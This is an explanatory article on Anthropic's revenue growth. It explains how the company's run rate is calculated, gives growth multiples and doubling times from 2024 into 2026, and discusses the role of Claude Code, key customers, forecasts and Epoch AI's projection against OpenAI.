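# Anthropic's revenue growth from $1 billion to $30 billion, and how it compares with other companies in history

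## What a revenue run rate measures, and what Anthropic sells

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company. It develops Claude, a family of AI models that write text and software, and earns money by selling access to them. Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded the company in 2021. It is based in San Francisco and is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, defines that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November.

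Anthropic is best known in business for how fast its revenue grew. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that its annualized revenue had risen from about $1 billion at the start of the year to more than $5 billion by August. Anthropic (2026) reported $14 billion on February 12, 2026. The figure was about $19 billion in early March, and on April 6 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news company Axios, wrote that month that he could find no company in any industry or era that had grown as fast at that level. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the remark in late May, when the figure had reached $47 billion.

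All of these numbers are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so Anthropic did not earn $9 billion in 2025 or $30 billion in the year to April 2026. Under US accounting rules (GAAP), it recognized $4.6 billion in revenue for 2025, about half its run rate at the end of the year. Most of that gap arises because revenue grew during the year, so the run rate at the end was well above the year's average.

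### Tokens, seats and subscriptions

Anthropic's larger business charges customers by how much they use its models. Customers connect their own software to Claude through an API, an interface between programs, and pay for each token, a small piece of text that the models read or write. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile from November 2026, lists $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written for Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper model. The prices are $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, which is meant for complex work, and $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Customers pay less for input they reuse and for batches of work that can wait.

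Because Anthropic charges by the token, its revenue can grow without new users when existing users turn to agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. A programmer who asks Opus 5.5 a question of 2,000 tokens and gets an answer of 500 pays about two cents. If the same programmer tells an agent to find and fix a fault, the agent might read two million tokens of code and test results and write 100,000. That job costs $10, with $8 for the reading and $2 for the writing, before any discount for reused input.

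Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer describes a bug or a new feature, and Claude Code reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and returns the changes for review. Customers can pay for it by the token or through a subscription.

Subscriptions are the smaller business. Individuals pay $20 a month for the Pro plan, or $100 or $200 for Max plans with higher usage limits. Teams pay $20 or $100 per seat per month on annual billing, depending on the type of seat. For large organizations, the self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 per seat per month with at least 20 seats, and Anthropic charges for usage separately at API rates. Subscribers to other plans can also buy more usage once they reach their limits, so they may end up paying mostly by volume. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising business in the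 S-1 and no plan for one.

According to Sacra, consumption revenue (fees based on usage) was $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of the total, and subscriptions were $6.9 billion, or 21%. About 11,900 businesses each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to the end of September, and together they supplied 74% of revenue in that period. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

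Anthropic sells directly and through the three largest cloud platforms: Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry. A company that already rents computers from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill. For sales through these platforms, Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the platform's fee as an expense. This is called gross accounting, and it complicates comparisons with OpenAI.

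### The formula

The usual way to compute a run rate is to take the latest month's revenue and multiply by 12. Anthropic does this only for subscriptions. Its formula is:

run rate = (consumption fees of the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription fees × 12)

Multiplying a 28-day figure by 13 covers 364 days, one day short of a year. A 28-day window also always contains four of each weekday. Calendar months vary in length and number of weekends, and that alone would cause swings in the figures for a product that people use at work.

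Anthropic's funding announcements gave run rates without explaining them. The formula became public in May 2026, when Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews attributed it to "a person familiar with the matter"; Willison (2026) reproduced the passage on May 31. The S-1 confirmed the formula in October; *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the company defines the measure in the same way. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the run rate for October 31 was still blank in the November 2 amendment. Anthropic filled it in on November 10, at about $81 billion.

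If a company collected $100 million in consumption fees over the last 28 days and takes in $20 million a month from subscriptions, its run rate is $1.3 billion plus $240 million, or $1.54 billion. If one customer paid an extra $10 million for a single large project during those 28 days, the run rate would be $130 million higher until the project's days dropped out of the 28-day window, even though the company received only $10 million for the project.

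Something similar may have happened at a much larger scale. An unnamed AI consultant told Axios in May 2026 that a client had spent $500 million in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. As Willison pointed out, twelve such months come to $6 billion, about an eighth of the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic announced that month. The story is anonymous and second-hand, so it illustrates how sensitive a run rate can be to one customer's unusual month, but it isn't grounds for adjusting Anthropic's figure.

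According to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026), Anthropic cautions in its filing that the run rate does not replace GAAP revenue, that it is not a forecast, and that nobody outside the company has verified it. The company adds that the figure can swing with usage over holidays and can include money from customers it later finds to have broken its usage policies. The run rate is based on internal data, and actual revenue may differ from it materially, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic also warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

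Some of these cautions are standard prospectus language, but for two of them we can estimate the size of the effect, or at least its direction. Anthropic estimated that customers in breach of its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the same share held in October, between $4 billion and $6 billion of the $81 billion came from accounts that the company might later close. The caution about holidays affects the $9 billion for the end of 2025. A 28-day window that closes on December 31 includes Christmas week, and if offices used Claude less that week, multiplying by 13 projected the dip over a whole year. The $9 billion would then be somewhat too low, making growth measured from it somewhat too high. Anthropic has not published enough to show by how much.

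### Growth multiples and doubling times

Two measures make it possible to compare growth across periods and companies. A growth multiple is later revenue divided by earlier revenue over a stated period. Anthropic's run rate went from about $1 billion to about $9 billion during 2025, a multiple of 9 in twelve months. (Expressed as a percentage this is growth of 800%, since the percentage counts only what was added. Mixing up the two is an easy mistake.)

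Doubling time is how long revenue takes to double at a given rate of growth. It equals the length of the period times ln 2 / ln(multiple), where ln is the natural logarithm. For 2025 that gives 12 × 0.693 / 2.197, or about 3.8 months. Doubling time puts growth over periods of different lengths on one scale, but it assumes that growth was steady within each period. It also ignores size, so a company doubling from $1 million can have the same doubling time as one doubling from $10 billion.

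### Why a year's revenue falls so far below the closing run rate

A company that grows ninefold in a year is much smaller for most of that year than at the end. Its revenue for the year includes the earlier months of lower sales, so it is well below the closing run rate, which is based only on sales at the end of the year, when they were highest.

If revenue grows by a constant percentage from an annual pace of *a* to an annual pace of *b*, the pace after a fraction *t* of the period is a × (b/a)^t. Averaging this over the whole period gives

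average pace = (b − a) / ln(b / a)

When the period is one year, the average pace is also the year's revenue. Dividing by *b* shows that the year's revenue as a share of the closing run rate depends only on the growth multiple:

| Growth multiple over the year | Year's revenue as a share of the closing run rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 95% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 9 | 40% |

When a company grows at 10% a year, its run rate is close to its annual revenue, so the difference rarely matters outside fast-growing industries. Anthropic is growing so quickly that its run rate is more than twice its revenue for the year, even though neither figure is wrong or exaggerated.

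The formula can be checked against Anthropic's accounts. The investment firm InterCapital puts the run rate at roughly $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion at the end of that year. Steady growth between those values would have produced revenue of (1,000 − 87) / ln(1,000 / 87), or about $374 million. Actual revenue for 2024 was about 3% higher, at $386 million, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), which takes its annual figures from the S-1.

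The formula fits 2025 less well. Run-rate growth from $1 billion to $9 billion gives an estimate of $3.6 billion in revenue, but Anthropic reported $4.6 billion. The gap is probably mainly due to uneven growth. At a constant growth rate, the run rate would have been about $4.3 billion at the end of August. Anthropic had passed $5 billion by some point in that month, and reaching a higher run rate sooner adds more revenue to the year's total. Applying the formula separately to the periods before and after the $5 billion mark raises the estimate to $3.9 billion if Anthropic crossed it at the end of August, or $4.3 billion if it did so at the end of July.

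The same effect explains why Anthropic's growth multiple depends on the measure. Its run rate grew 9-fold in 2025, but its reported revenue grew almost 12-fold, from $386 million to $4,585 million. Growth in annual revenue reflects the change in average pace from one year to the next, so it includes part of the even faster growth of 2024. Comparing Anthropic's run rate with another company's annual revenue can therefore mislead in either direction.

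Using a shorter period narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Ehsan multiplied reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026 by four and got $67.8 billion, compared with the $81 billion run rate for October 31. The quarter is centered on mid-August and the run rate's 28-day window on October 17, two months later.

### The two-week lag

The consumption part of Anthropic's run rate is about two weeks out of date on the day Anthropic calculates it, so it trails the current pace of sales while revenue is growing. The total for a 28-day window reflects the average pace over those days. When growth is steady, that average is very close to the pace in the middle of the window, 14 days before it closes.

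A two-week lag in the run rate would go unnoticed at a company that doubles every ten years. At Anthropic's 2025 doubling time of 3.8 months, two weeks of growth adds about 9%, which may account for some of the 2025 revenue that the averaging formula misses. The same correction would raise the 2024 estimate to about $410 million, which is too high, so these checks are accurate to within perhaps 10%. The lag mattered more in early 2026, when the run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the 96 days to April 6. At that pace, two weeks of growth adds about 19%. If growth was steady, the window closed on the day of the announcement, and the subscription figure lagged as much as the consumption figure, customers were by then spending at a rate of nearly $36 billion a year.

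## From the first sales to $9 billion: 2023 to the end of 2025

Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023. That September it told investors that its sales were running at $100 million a year and that it expected to pass $500 million by the end of 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI startup Anthropic reportedly on track to deliver $850M* (2023). InterCapital and the technology news site VentureBeat both put the run rate for January 2024 lower, at $87 million.

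Sales may have dipped over the winter, but it is at least as likely that the two figures measure slightly different things or that someone rounded the first one up. Anthropic's accounts don't show which explanation is right, because steady growth from $100 million would have produced $391 million of revenue in 2024, which fits the actual $386 million about as well as the estimate that starts from $87 million. Whichever figure is used, the run rate barely changed in the last months of 2023, and the fast growth began in 2024.

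Asplund's *Claude Code vs. Cursor* cites estimates from the research firm Sacra that put Anthropic's run rate at $316 million in March 2024 and $800 million in September. Both look too high. If the run rate had passed through those two points as it rose from $87 million to $1 billion, Anthropic would have brought in more than $500 million over the year, well above what it recorded.

From January to December 2024 the run rate grew about 11.5-fold, doubling every 3.4 months on average. The Decoder's *Anthropic's revenue surge reportedly fuels talk of trillion-dollar valuation* gives a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product) of minus 94% for 2024, so each dollar of sales cost Anthropic $1.94 to deliver. In 2025 the margin was plus 40%. Selling below cost may have helped Anthropic win its first customers, but it can't be the main explanation for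 the growth, which was nearly as fast in 2025 with a positive margin.

### The $1 billion mark and the steps of 2025

Sources disagree slightly about when the run rate reached $1 billion. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was "nearly $1 billion" in December 2024 (*Exclusive-Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI*, 2025). VentureBeat reported that it was $1 billion by that month, while The Decoder reported that it was still under $1 billion in 2024. Anthropic says it reached $1 billion at "the beginning of 2025". These accounts are all compatible with a run rate that was just short of $1 billion in December and passed it around New Year. The exact date somewhat affects the growth rate. Ninefold growth over 13 months is equivalent to 7.6-fold growth a year, and over 11 months it is equivalent to 11-fold.

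PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Annualized Revenue Reaches $1.4 Billion* cites a report by the news site The Information that the run rate was $1.4 billion in early March. One of Reuters' sources said that the run rate crossed $2 billion around the end of March and reached $3 billion at the end of May.

The March figures imply growth of 43% in less than a month, but part of that jump probably comes from how the first figure was calculated. GuruFocus' *Anthropic's Revenue Surges to $1.4 Billion, Driven by Claude AI* (2025) equates the $1.4 billion with monthly revenue of more than $115 million. If that month was February, the latest full month as of early March, the figure describes the pace in mid-February, and the climb to $2 billion took about six weeks.

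The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives $4 billion for July. Anthropic then announced that it had passed $5 billion by August, "just eight months" after reaching $1 billion. *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), by the industry research group Epoch AI, gives seven months for the same growth. Seven months fits better with Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which is higher than it would have been if the company had reached $5 billion later.

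*Anthropic acquires Bun* (Willison, 2025) lists $7 billion in October among the figures that Anthropic had published. Anthropic also published the $9 billion figure for the end of the year, but only in April 2026, in the announcement that Willison quotes. In early December, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the company was on track for close to $10 billion. A Christmas lull in office work could explain some of the difference.

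| Date | Run rate | Origin of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | $87 million | Press |
| Around New Year 2025 | about $1 billion | Company and press |
| Early March 2025 | $1.4 billion | Press |
| End of March 2025 | $2 billion | Press |
| End of May 2025 | $3 billion | Press |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | Press |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | Company |
| October 2025 | $7 billion | Company |
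| End of December 2025 | about $9 billion | Company |

In percentage terms, Anthropic's run rate grew faster early in 2025 than later in the year. It doubled every 3.0 to 3.4 months as it rose from $1 billion to $5 billion in the first seven or eight months, then every 4.7 to 5.9 months as it rose to $9 billion in the remaining four or five. In dollars, growth sped up, from $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion a month in the first period to between $0.8 billion and $1 billion a month in the second.

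In February 2026, Anthropic said its revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years, and Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) repeats the claim. The series supports it for January 2024 to December 2025, when the run rate rose 103-fold, or just over tenfold a year. The claim is harder to check further back because Claude was not yet on sale in February 2023. From the $100 million of September 2023 to the end of 2025, growth was about sevenfold a year.

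### Coding tools and the API

Much of Anthropic's early revenue came from software companies that built Claude into their own products and paid by the token. The best-known example is Cursor, a code editor made by the startup Anysphere. When a programmer using Cursor asks Claude to change a program, Cursor sends the request and the relevant code to Anthropic's API and pays for the tokens out of what it charges the programmer. Anthropic earned more as Cursor's users used Claude more, without having to find those users itself.

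Asplund attributes the surge of early 2025 to such customers. Besides Cursor, he names Bolt.new and Vercel's v0, two services that build working web applications from a typed description. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, began offering Claude in 2024. The design company Figma had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but chose Claude for Figma Make, which turns written instructions into prototypes. Figma's head of AI products told Kahn that Claude's code generation was "consistently impressive".

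Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders at companies in 2025 and estimated that Claude had 42% of the code-generation market and OpenAI had 21%, VentureBeat reported that August. OpenAI disputes Menlo's figures for the wider business market.

Better evidence comes from data that both companies gave their investors that summer. According to Kahn, Anthropic reported $3.1 billion from its API and OpenAI reported $2.9 billion. Anthropic was ahead in this business even though OpenAI's total run rate was $13 billion in August, more than twice Anthropic's. The $3.1 billion must be a run rate or a forecast, because Anthropic recognized only $2.5 billion of revenue from all its products in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra. If it was a run rate, the API made up between 60% and 80% of Anthropic's sales at that point.

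Businesses also used Claude for work other than coding. The drug company Novo Nordisk told Kahn that a system built around Claude had cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 to 15 minutes. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some work in Excel and PowerPoint after finding that it did better there. Amazon, which had committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, helped bring in customers through its cloud platform. By September 2025, Anthropic counted more than 300,000 business customers, and the number of accounts worth over $100,000 a year had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months.

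### Claude Code in 2025

Anthropic began selling its own coding tool, Claude Code, to the programmers it had been reaching through Cursor and Copilot. It released the agent in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. In early August, VentureBeat reported that Claude Code's run rate had doubled within weeks to nearly $400 million. At the start of September, Anthropic reported a run rate of more than $500 million and said usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

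In November, six months after its general release, Claude Code reached $1 billion. Anthropic announced this in early December, along with its purchase of Bun, a company that makes software for running JavaScript programs. Claude Code already relied on that software. Anthropic listed Netflix, Spotify, KPMG, L'Oréal and Salesforce among the companies using Claude Code.

Published figures suggest that Claude Code directly accounted for between an eighth and a sixth of the growth in Anthropic's run rate from the start of 2025 to November. It supplied about 10% of the run rate in late August. In November it supplied $1 billion out of a total of between $7 billion and $9 billion, or 11% to 14%, and that total had risen by $6 billion to $8 billion since the start of the year. Claude Code's role in 2025 therefore appears smaller than Willison had suspected when he thought it made up a large chunk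 of the revenue, and smaller than VentureBeat later suggested when it called Anthropic's growth "to a remarkable degree, a single-product story".

That calculation has two weaknesses. Many people used Claude Code through a general Claude subscription, and neither announcement explains how Anthropic divided those fees between Claude Code and its other products. Claude Code may also have led companies to buy other Anthropic products, as Kahn suggests in writing that it "supercharged Claude's adoption". Even so, most of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from other sources, mainly other companies' use of the API. But Claude Code was growing faster than the rest of the business. Its run rate doubled in under three months that autumn, while Anthropic's total run rate took about five months to double.

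### Dependence on two customers

Selling through other companies' coding tools made Anthropic dependent on a few buyers. In August 2025, VentureBeat's sources said that Cursor and GitHub Copilot accounted for about $1.2 billion of the run rate when the total was $4 billion, or 30%. (The article also describes their share as nearly a quarter, which is correct if the total is the $5 billion of that August.)

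The stock-market prospectus later confirmed the scale but did not name the customers. Two customers each contributed 12% of revenue in 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), which cites Reuters. That is about $550 million each. QbitAI treats the idea that they are Cursor and Copilot as a plausible guess by investors.

Copilot and Cursor both let users choose among models from several companies, so either could move work away from Claude without rebuilding its product. Microsoft, which owns Copilot, had a reason to do so because it had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Cursor had one because Claude Code competed with it directly. Most of the pressure in August 2025 was over price. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5, and VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4 cost roughly seven times as much per token as GPT-5 for certain tasks. QbitAI notes that many of Anthropic's other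 large customers had no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

Cursor depended on Anthropic too. In June 2025, its maker, Anysphere, angered many users by raising prices, which it blamed partly on Anthropic. Anysphere has since built its own coding model, Composer 2.5, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sacra.

Losing one of the two largest customers would have done less damage than its share of revenue implies, provided that sales to everyone else kept growing. At its average growth rate in 2025, Anthropic would have replaced 12% of its revenue in about three weeks. A source close to the company told VentureBeat that the rest of the business had grown more than elevenfold in a year. The larger danger was that whatever drove one of the two away, such as a cheaper model of equal quality, would also drive away other customers. Anthropic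 became less dependent on its largest customers as it grew. Sacra reports that no customer exceeded 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though the five largest still made up about a quarter.

### What Anthropic expected

Anthropic repeatedly forecast less growth than it got. Three months after telling investors to expect more than $500 million by the end of 2024, it raised the figure to at least $850 million, Heeter and Palazzolo reported in December 2023 in *Anthropic Projects At Least $850 Million in Annualized Revenue Rate Next Year*. For 2025, its base forecast was $2 billion in revenue and its optimistic forecast was $3.7 billion to $4 billion, according to GuruFocus. In August 2025, it told investors that it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026. In mid-December, it projected a run rate of $32 billion for the end of 2026, according to Muppidi's *How Anthropic Could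 Hit $100 Billion in Annualized Revenue This Year*.

| Forecast made in | What Anthropic expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Run rate above $500 million at the end of 2024 | About $1 billion |
| December 2023 | Run rate of at least $850 million at the end of 2024 | About $1 billion |
| Early 2025 | $2 billion of revenue in 2025, or up to $4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| August 2025 | Up to $26 billion in 2026 | $33.2 billion in the first nine months |
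| December 2025 | Run rate of $32 billion at the end of 2026 | Over $30 billion by April 6, 2026 |

The December projection is the most informative because Anthropic made it after two years of roughly tenfold growth. An increase from $9 billion to $32 billion is 3.6-fold, so the company was planning for its growth to slow sharply. Some of the gap may reflect caution, since companies have reasons to give investors forecasts they are confident of beating. But the forecasts also guided how much computing capacity Anthropic ordered. Amodei said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth and was short of computing power because demand had grown much faster.

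In public, Amodei was more optimistic. He told Fortune for a December 2025 profile that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI as the largest AI company by revenue, and that this was perhaps the most likely outcome within a year (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In August 2025, OpenAI's run rate had been about 2.6 times Anthropic's.

### Epoch AI's projection

In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated when the two companies' revenues would cross. It collected run rates from company announcements and press reports, starting from when each company first reported $1 billion, and fitted an exponential trend to each series. Revenue that follows an exponential trend multiplies by the same factor every year and forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

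Anthropic's revenue grew by an estimated factor of 10 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 12. OpenAI's grew by a factor of 3.4, with an interval of 3.3 to 3.6. The trends fit the data closely, with an R² (the share of the variation the trend explains) of 0.98 for Anthropic and 0.99 for OpenAI.

If both trends continued, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's would grow by a factor of 10 / 3.4, or about 2.9, each year. The two companies' revenues would be equal in August 2026, at about $43 billion. The same trends give $4.3 billion for Anthropic and $12.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2025, close to the actual figures of $5 billion and $13 billion. The 90% interval for the crossing runs from February 2026 to April 2027. It covers only the statistical noise in the data, and Epoch AI cautions that it is not an overall forecast.

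Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had already slowed. It fitted a second model that allowed the growth rate to change once, and the best fit put the change in July 2025, with revenue growing sevenfold per year after that. Even with a penalty for its extra complexity, the second model was favored by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1, which Epoch AI describes as a moderate preference. At the slower rate, the projected date for Anthropic to overtake OpenAI moves to December 2026, when OpenAI's revenue would be about $65 billion on its own trend.

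The projection assumed that each company's growth rate would hold as it became larger. Epoch AI called this "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", since growth this fast often slows as markets fill up, competitors respond and prices fall. It noted that the companies expected slower growth, with OpenAI reportedly budgeting for about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic for 4 times or less. Those forecasts still implied that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in 2026 or 2027. The projection also relied on press reports whose amounts and dates could be wrong, and it treated the two companies' run rates as comparable.

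Anthropic's revenue soon rose above even the faster of the two trends. That trend, growing tenfold a year to reach $43 billion in August 2026, would have put revenue at about $20 billion in early April, when Anthropic announced that it had passed $30 billion.

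## From $9 billion to $30 billion: January to April 2026

Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first 96 days of 2026. At its average pace in 2025, the same growth would have taken six and a half months.

On February 12, Anthropic announced a run rate of $14 billion and a $30 billion funding round led by the investment firm Coatue and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC. In early March, Bloomberg reported that the run rate had passed $19 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud*. On April 6, Anthropic announced a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for computing capacity, and said its run rate was above $30 billion. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) gives the same figures for March and April.

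| Step | Days | Growth per month | Doubling time | Added per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $9 billion to $14 billion (December 31 to February 12) | 43 | 37% | 67 days | $3.5 billion |
| $14 billion to $19 billion (February 12 to about March 5) | 21 | 56% | 48 days | $7.2 billion |
| $19 billion to $30 billion (about March 5 to April 6) | 32 | 54% | 49 days | $10.5 billion |
| Whole period | 96 | 46% | 55 days | $6.7 billion |

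The run rate rose by at most about $1 billion a month during 2025, and by March 2026 it was rising about ten times as fast.

Only the first date in the table is a measurement date, because Anthropic gave $9 billion as its figure for the end of 2025. February 12 and April 6 are announcement dates, and March 5 stands in for "early March". An announcement can come well after the measurement. On April 20, when Anthropic announced another computing deal, this one with Amazon, it again gave its run rate as above $30 billion. Two more weeks of growth at the same pace would have brought it to about $36 billion. It is much more likely that Anthropic was reusing an old number than that growth had stopped, because the run rate passed $47 billion in May.

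The doubling times for the second and third steps in the table depend on when in March the run rate passed $19 billion, which we don't know exactly. They are 39 and 55 days if it was March 1, but 59 and 41 days if it was March 10, so we can't tell which step was faster. The comparison before and after February 12 is more reliable, with a doubling time of 67 days before and 48 days after. If a Christmas lull lowered the December figure, growth in the first six weeks was slower than it looks, and the true speedup was larger.

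Growth also continued through a dispute with the US government. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from military work. The company warned that this could cost it billions in revenue, and more than a hundred business customers had doubts about staying, according to VentureBeat. Any losses were too small to show in the total, which rose by $11 billion between early March and April 6.

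### Agents that could finish long tasks

The most common explanation for the acceleration is that coding agents became reliable enough to work on long tasks alone. A slightly better model can make a much more useful agent, because an agent takes many steps and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes 37% of tasks that have 100 steps. At 99.9%, it completes 90%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents run tests and fix some of their own errors.

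*An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter by You and Bye (2026), places this threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Amodei described an earlier version of the same constraint in May 2026, when he said that Claude Code would not have worked in 2022 because the models were too weak, according to traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*.

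The timing is consistent with Opus 4.5 having sped up Anthropic's growth, if we allow for a delay. Growth had been slowing in the second half of 2025, picked up in January, and picked up again after mid-February. A lag of two or three months is plausible because companies need some weeks to try a new model and put it to work. But Anthropic also launched more than thirty products and features in January, including Cowork, which applies Claude Code's abilities to general office work, and it released Opus 4.6 in early February. The timing therefore supports better agents as a cause of the growth, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.5 in particular was responsible.

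Claude Code's own sales are more direct evidence. On February 12, Anthropic put the product's run rate at more than $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year. Weekly users had doubled since January 1, and business subscriptions had quadrupled. Anthropic also cited an outside estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, twice the share of a month earlier.

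Claude Code had reached $1 billion in November, so it probably began the year at $1 billion to $1.25 billion and added $1.25 billion to $1.5 billion by February 12. That is 25% to 30% of the $5 billion the whole company added, and about twice Claude Code's share of growth in 2025.

The rest of the business also grew quickly, from just under $8 billion to about $11.5 billion in the same six weeks. At that rate it would double in around two and a half months, compared with 3.8 months for the company as a whole in 2025. Some of this growth came from coding, because a better model makes the agents in Cursor, GitHub Copilot and similar tools more useful. Anthropic's announcements that spring did not separate coding from other uses of the API, so the full contribution of coding agents cannot be calculated, but it was above 25% to 30%, possibly well above.

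There is less evidence about what drove growth after February 12, although three-quarters of the period's growth came after that date. Anthropic gave no new figure for Claude Code in April. If the product's run rate had kept doubling every 43 days, it would have reached about $5.9 billion on April 6, a fifth of the company's total. In Lauricella's *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, called Claude Code "the biggest catalyst" for revenue, but he cited the same $2.5 billion figure from February. Coding agents were probably the main cause of growth throughout the period, but for March and early April that conclusion is based on extending a trend rather than on sales figures.

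### More tokens for each task

Agents also raise revenue from existing customers, because an agent uses tens to hundreds of times as many tokens as a chat, according to Caixin Global (2026). Token use was climbing across the industry. On OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, usage in April was seven to eight times what it had been a year earlier, according to Caixin Global. OpenAI's token use rose from 6 billion to 15 billion per minute between October and March, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. At that rate, it doubled in almost four months, about twice as long as Anthropic's run rate took to double in early 2026. The periods don't match exactly and tokens aren't the same as revenue, but rising demand for agents in general probably explains only part of Anthropic's growth, and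 Anthropic was also getting a larger share of that demand.

Anthropic's February figures are rough evidence that most of Claude Code's growth came from new users rather than heavier use per person. Revenue and the number of users both roughly doubled in the same six weeks. If heavier use had been the main cause, revenue would have risen much faster than the number of users.

Flat-rate subscriptions weaken the test because a subscriber on a $100 plan pays the same for one million tokens as for ten million, up to the plan's limit. Heavier use by subscribers therefore raises Anthropic's costs but not its revenue. The effect of longer tasks on revenue would show up among customers who pay by the token. These customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue, but the company did not report how much each of them used.

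### Customers spending over $1 million a year

In February 2026, Anthropic had more than 500 customers who each spent over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier. By April 6 it had more than 1,000. The count doubled in at most 53 days, and the run rate doubled about as fast over the same weeks. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the stock-market filing in October put the number of these customers at nearly 2,000.

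The threshold is lower than it sounds, because Anthropic counts these customers "on an annualized basis". If it uses the same formula as for its run rate, a company that pays by the token qualifies by spending about $77,000 in a single 28-day period.

The count could have doubled without 500 large companies signing up. Suppose Anthropic had 500 customers spending above $1 million and another 500 spending between $500,000 and $1 million. If they all doubled their spending, the count would rise to 1,000 with no new customers. The figures show that large customers were spending much more, but not how many of them were new.

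Earlier figures suggest that growth came from both more large customers and higher spending per customer. In the year to February 2026, the number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year grew sevenfold, while the total run rate grew about tenfold. If these customers' share of revenue stayed about the same, their average spending rose by roughly 40%, and most of the growth came from the increase in their number, which includes smaller customers who began spending more than $100,000.

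Individual subscribers mattered much less for revenue. In April Anthropic reported a sharp rise in use of its free, Pro and Max plans, but a million new Pro subscribers at $20 a month would add only $240 million to the run rate, about 1% of its $21 billion increase between December and April.

### Bills that nobody had planned

Under a traditional software contract, a company agrees on a number of seats and knows the cost in advance. When it pays by the token, every employee who starts an agent spends the company's money, and the bill arrives later. A company with 1,000 developers who each give an agent one $10 job per working day spends $200,000 in 28 days, which adds $2.6 million to Anthropic's run rate. If the developers like the results and start five jobs a day, the company's contribution to the run rate rises to $13 million without a new contract.

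Some buyers lost control of their spending in this way. The most extreme case is the unnamed client Willison noted, which spent $500 million in one month. Lauricella mentioned complaints from companies whose costs had gone from nothing to $10 million because of what individual developers were doing. Rolfes cited Uber, which "supposedly" received a huge bill and decided it was far too much.

Anthropic's pricing may have added to the problem. In May, Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that difficulty meeting demand had led the company to shift toward usage-based pricing, under which the customer rather than Anthropic bears the cost when an agent runs all night. Part of the growth that spring may therefore have come from charging for use that a flat-fee subscription had previously covered, though Anthropic did not publish how much.

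This kind of revenue can disappear quickly. Rolfes described it as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", and a customer shocked by a bill can cap spending the same day.

But there is little evidence that accidental spending made up much of the $30 billion. The known cases are few and mostly second-hand. If much of the spring's revenue had been a mistake, the run rate should have fallen within a month or two, once finance departments had seen the bills. Instead it rose to $47 billion in May and $81 billion at the end of October, so the total was not a temporary spike. Many of the customers from March could still have cut back, with new demand hiding the drop in their spending.

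### The 80-fold statement

On May 6, at Anthropic's Code with Claude developer conference in San Francisco, Amodei explained why customers kept running into usage limits. He said the company had planned for growth of up to tenfold a year but had seen 80-fold. Several versions of this statement circulated, some of them wrong.

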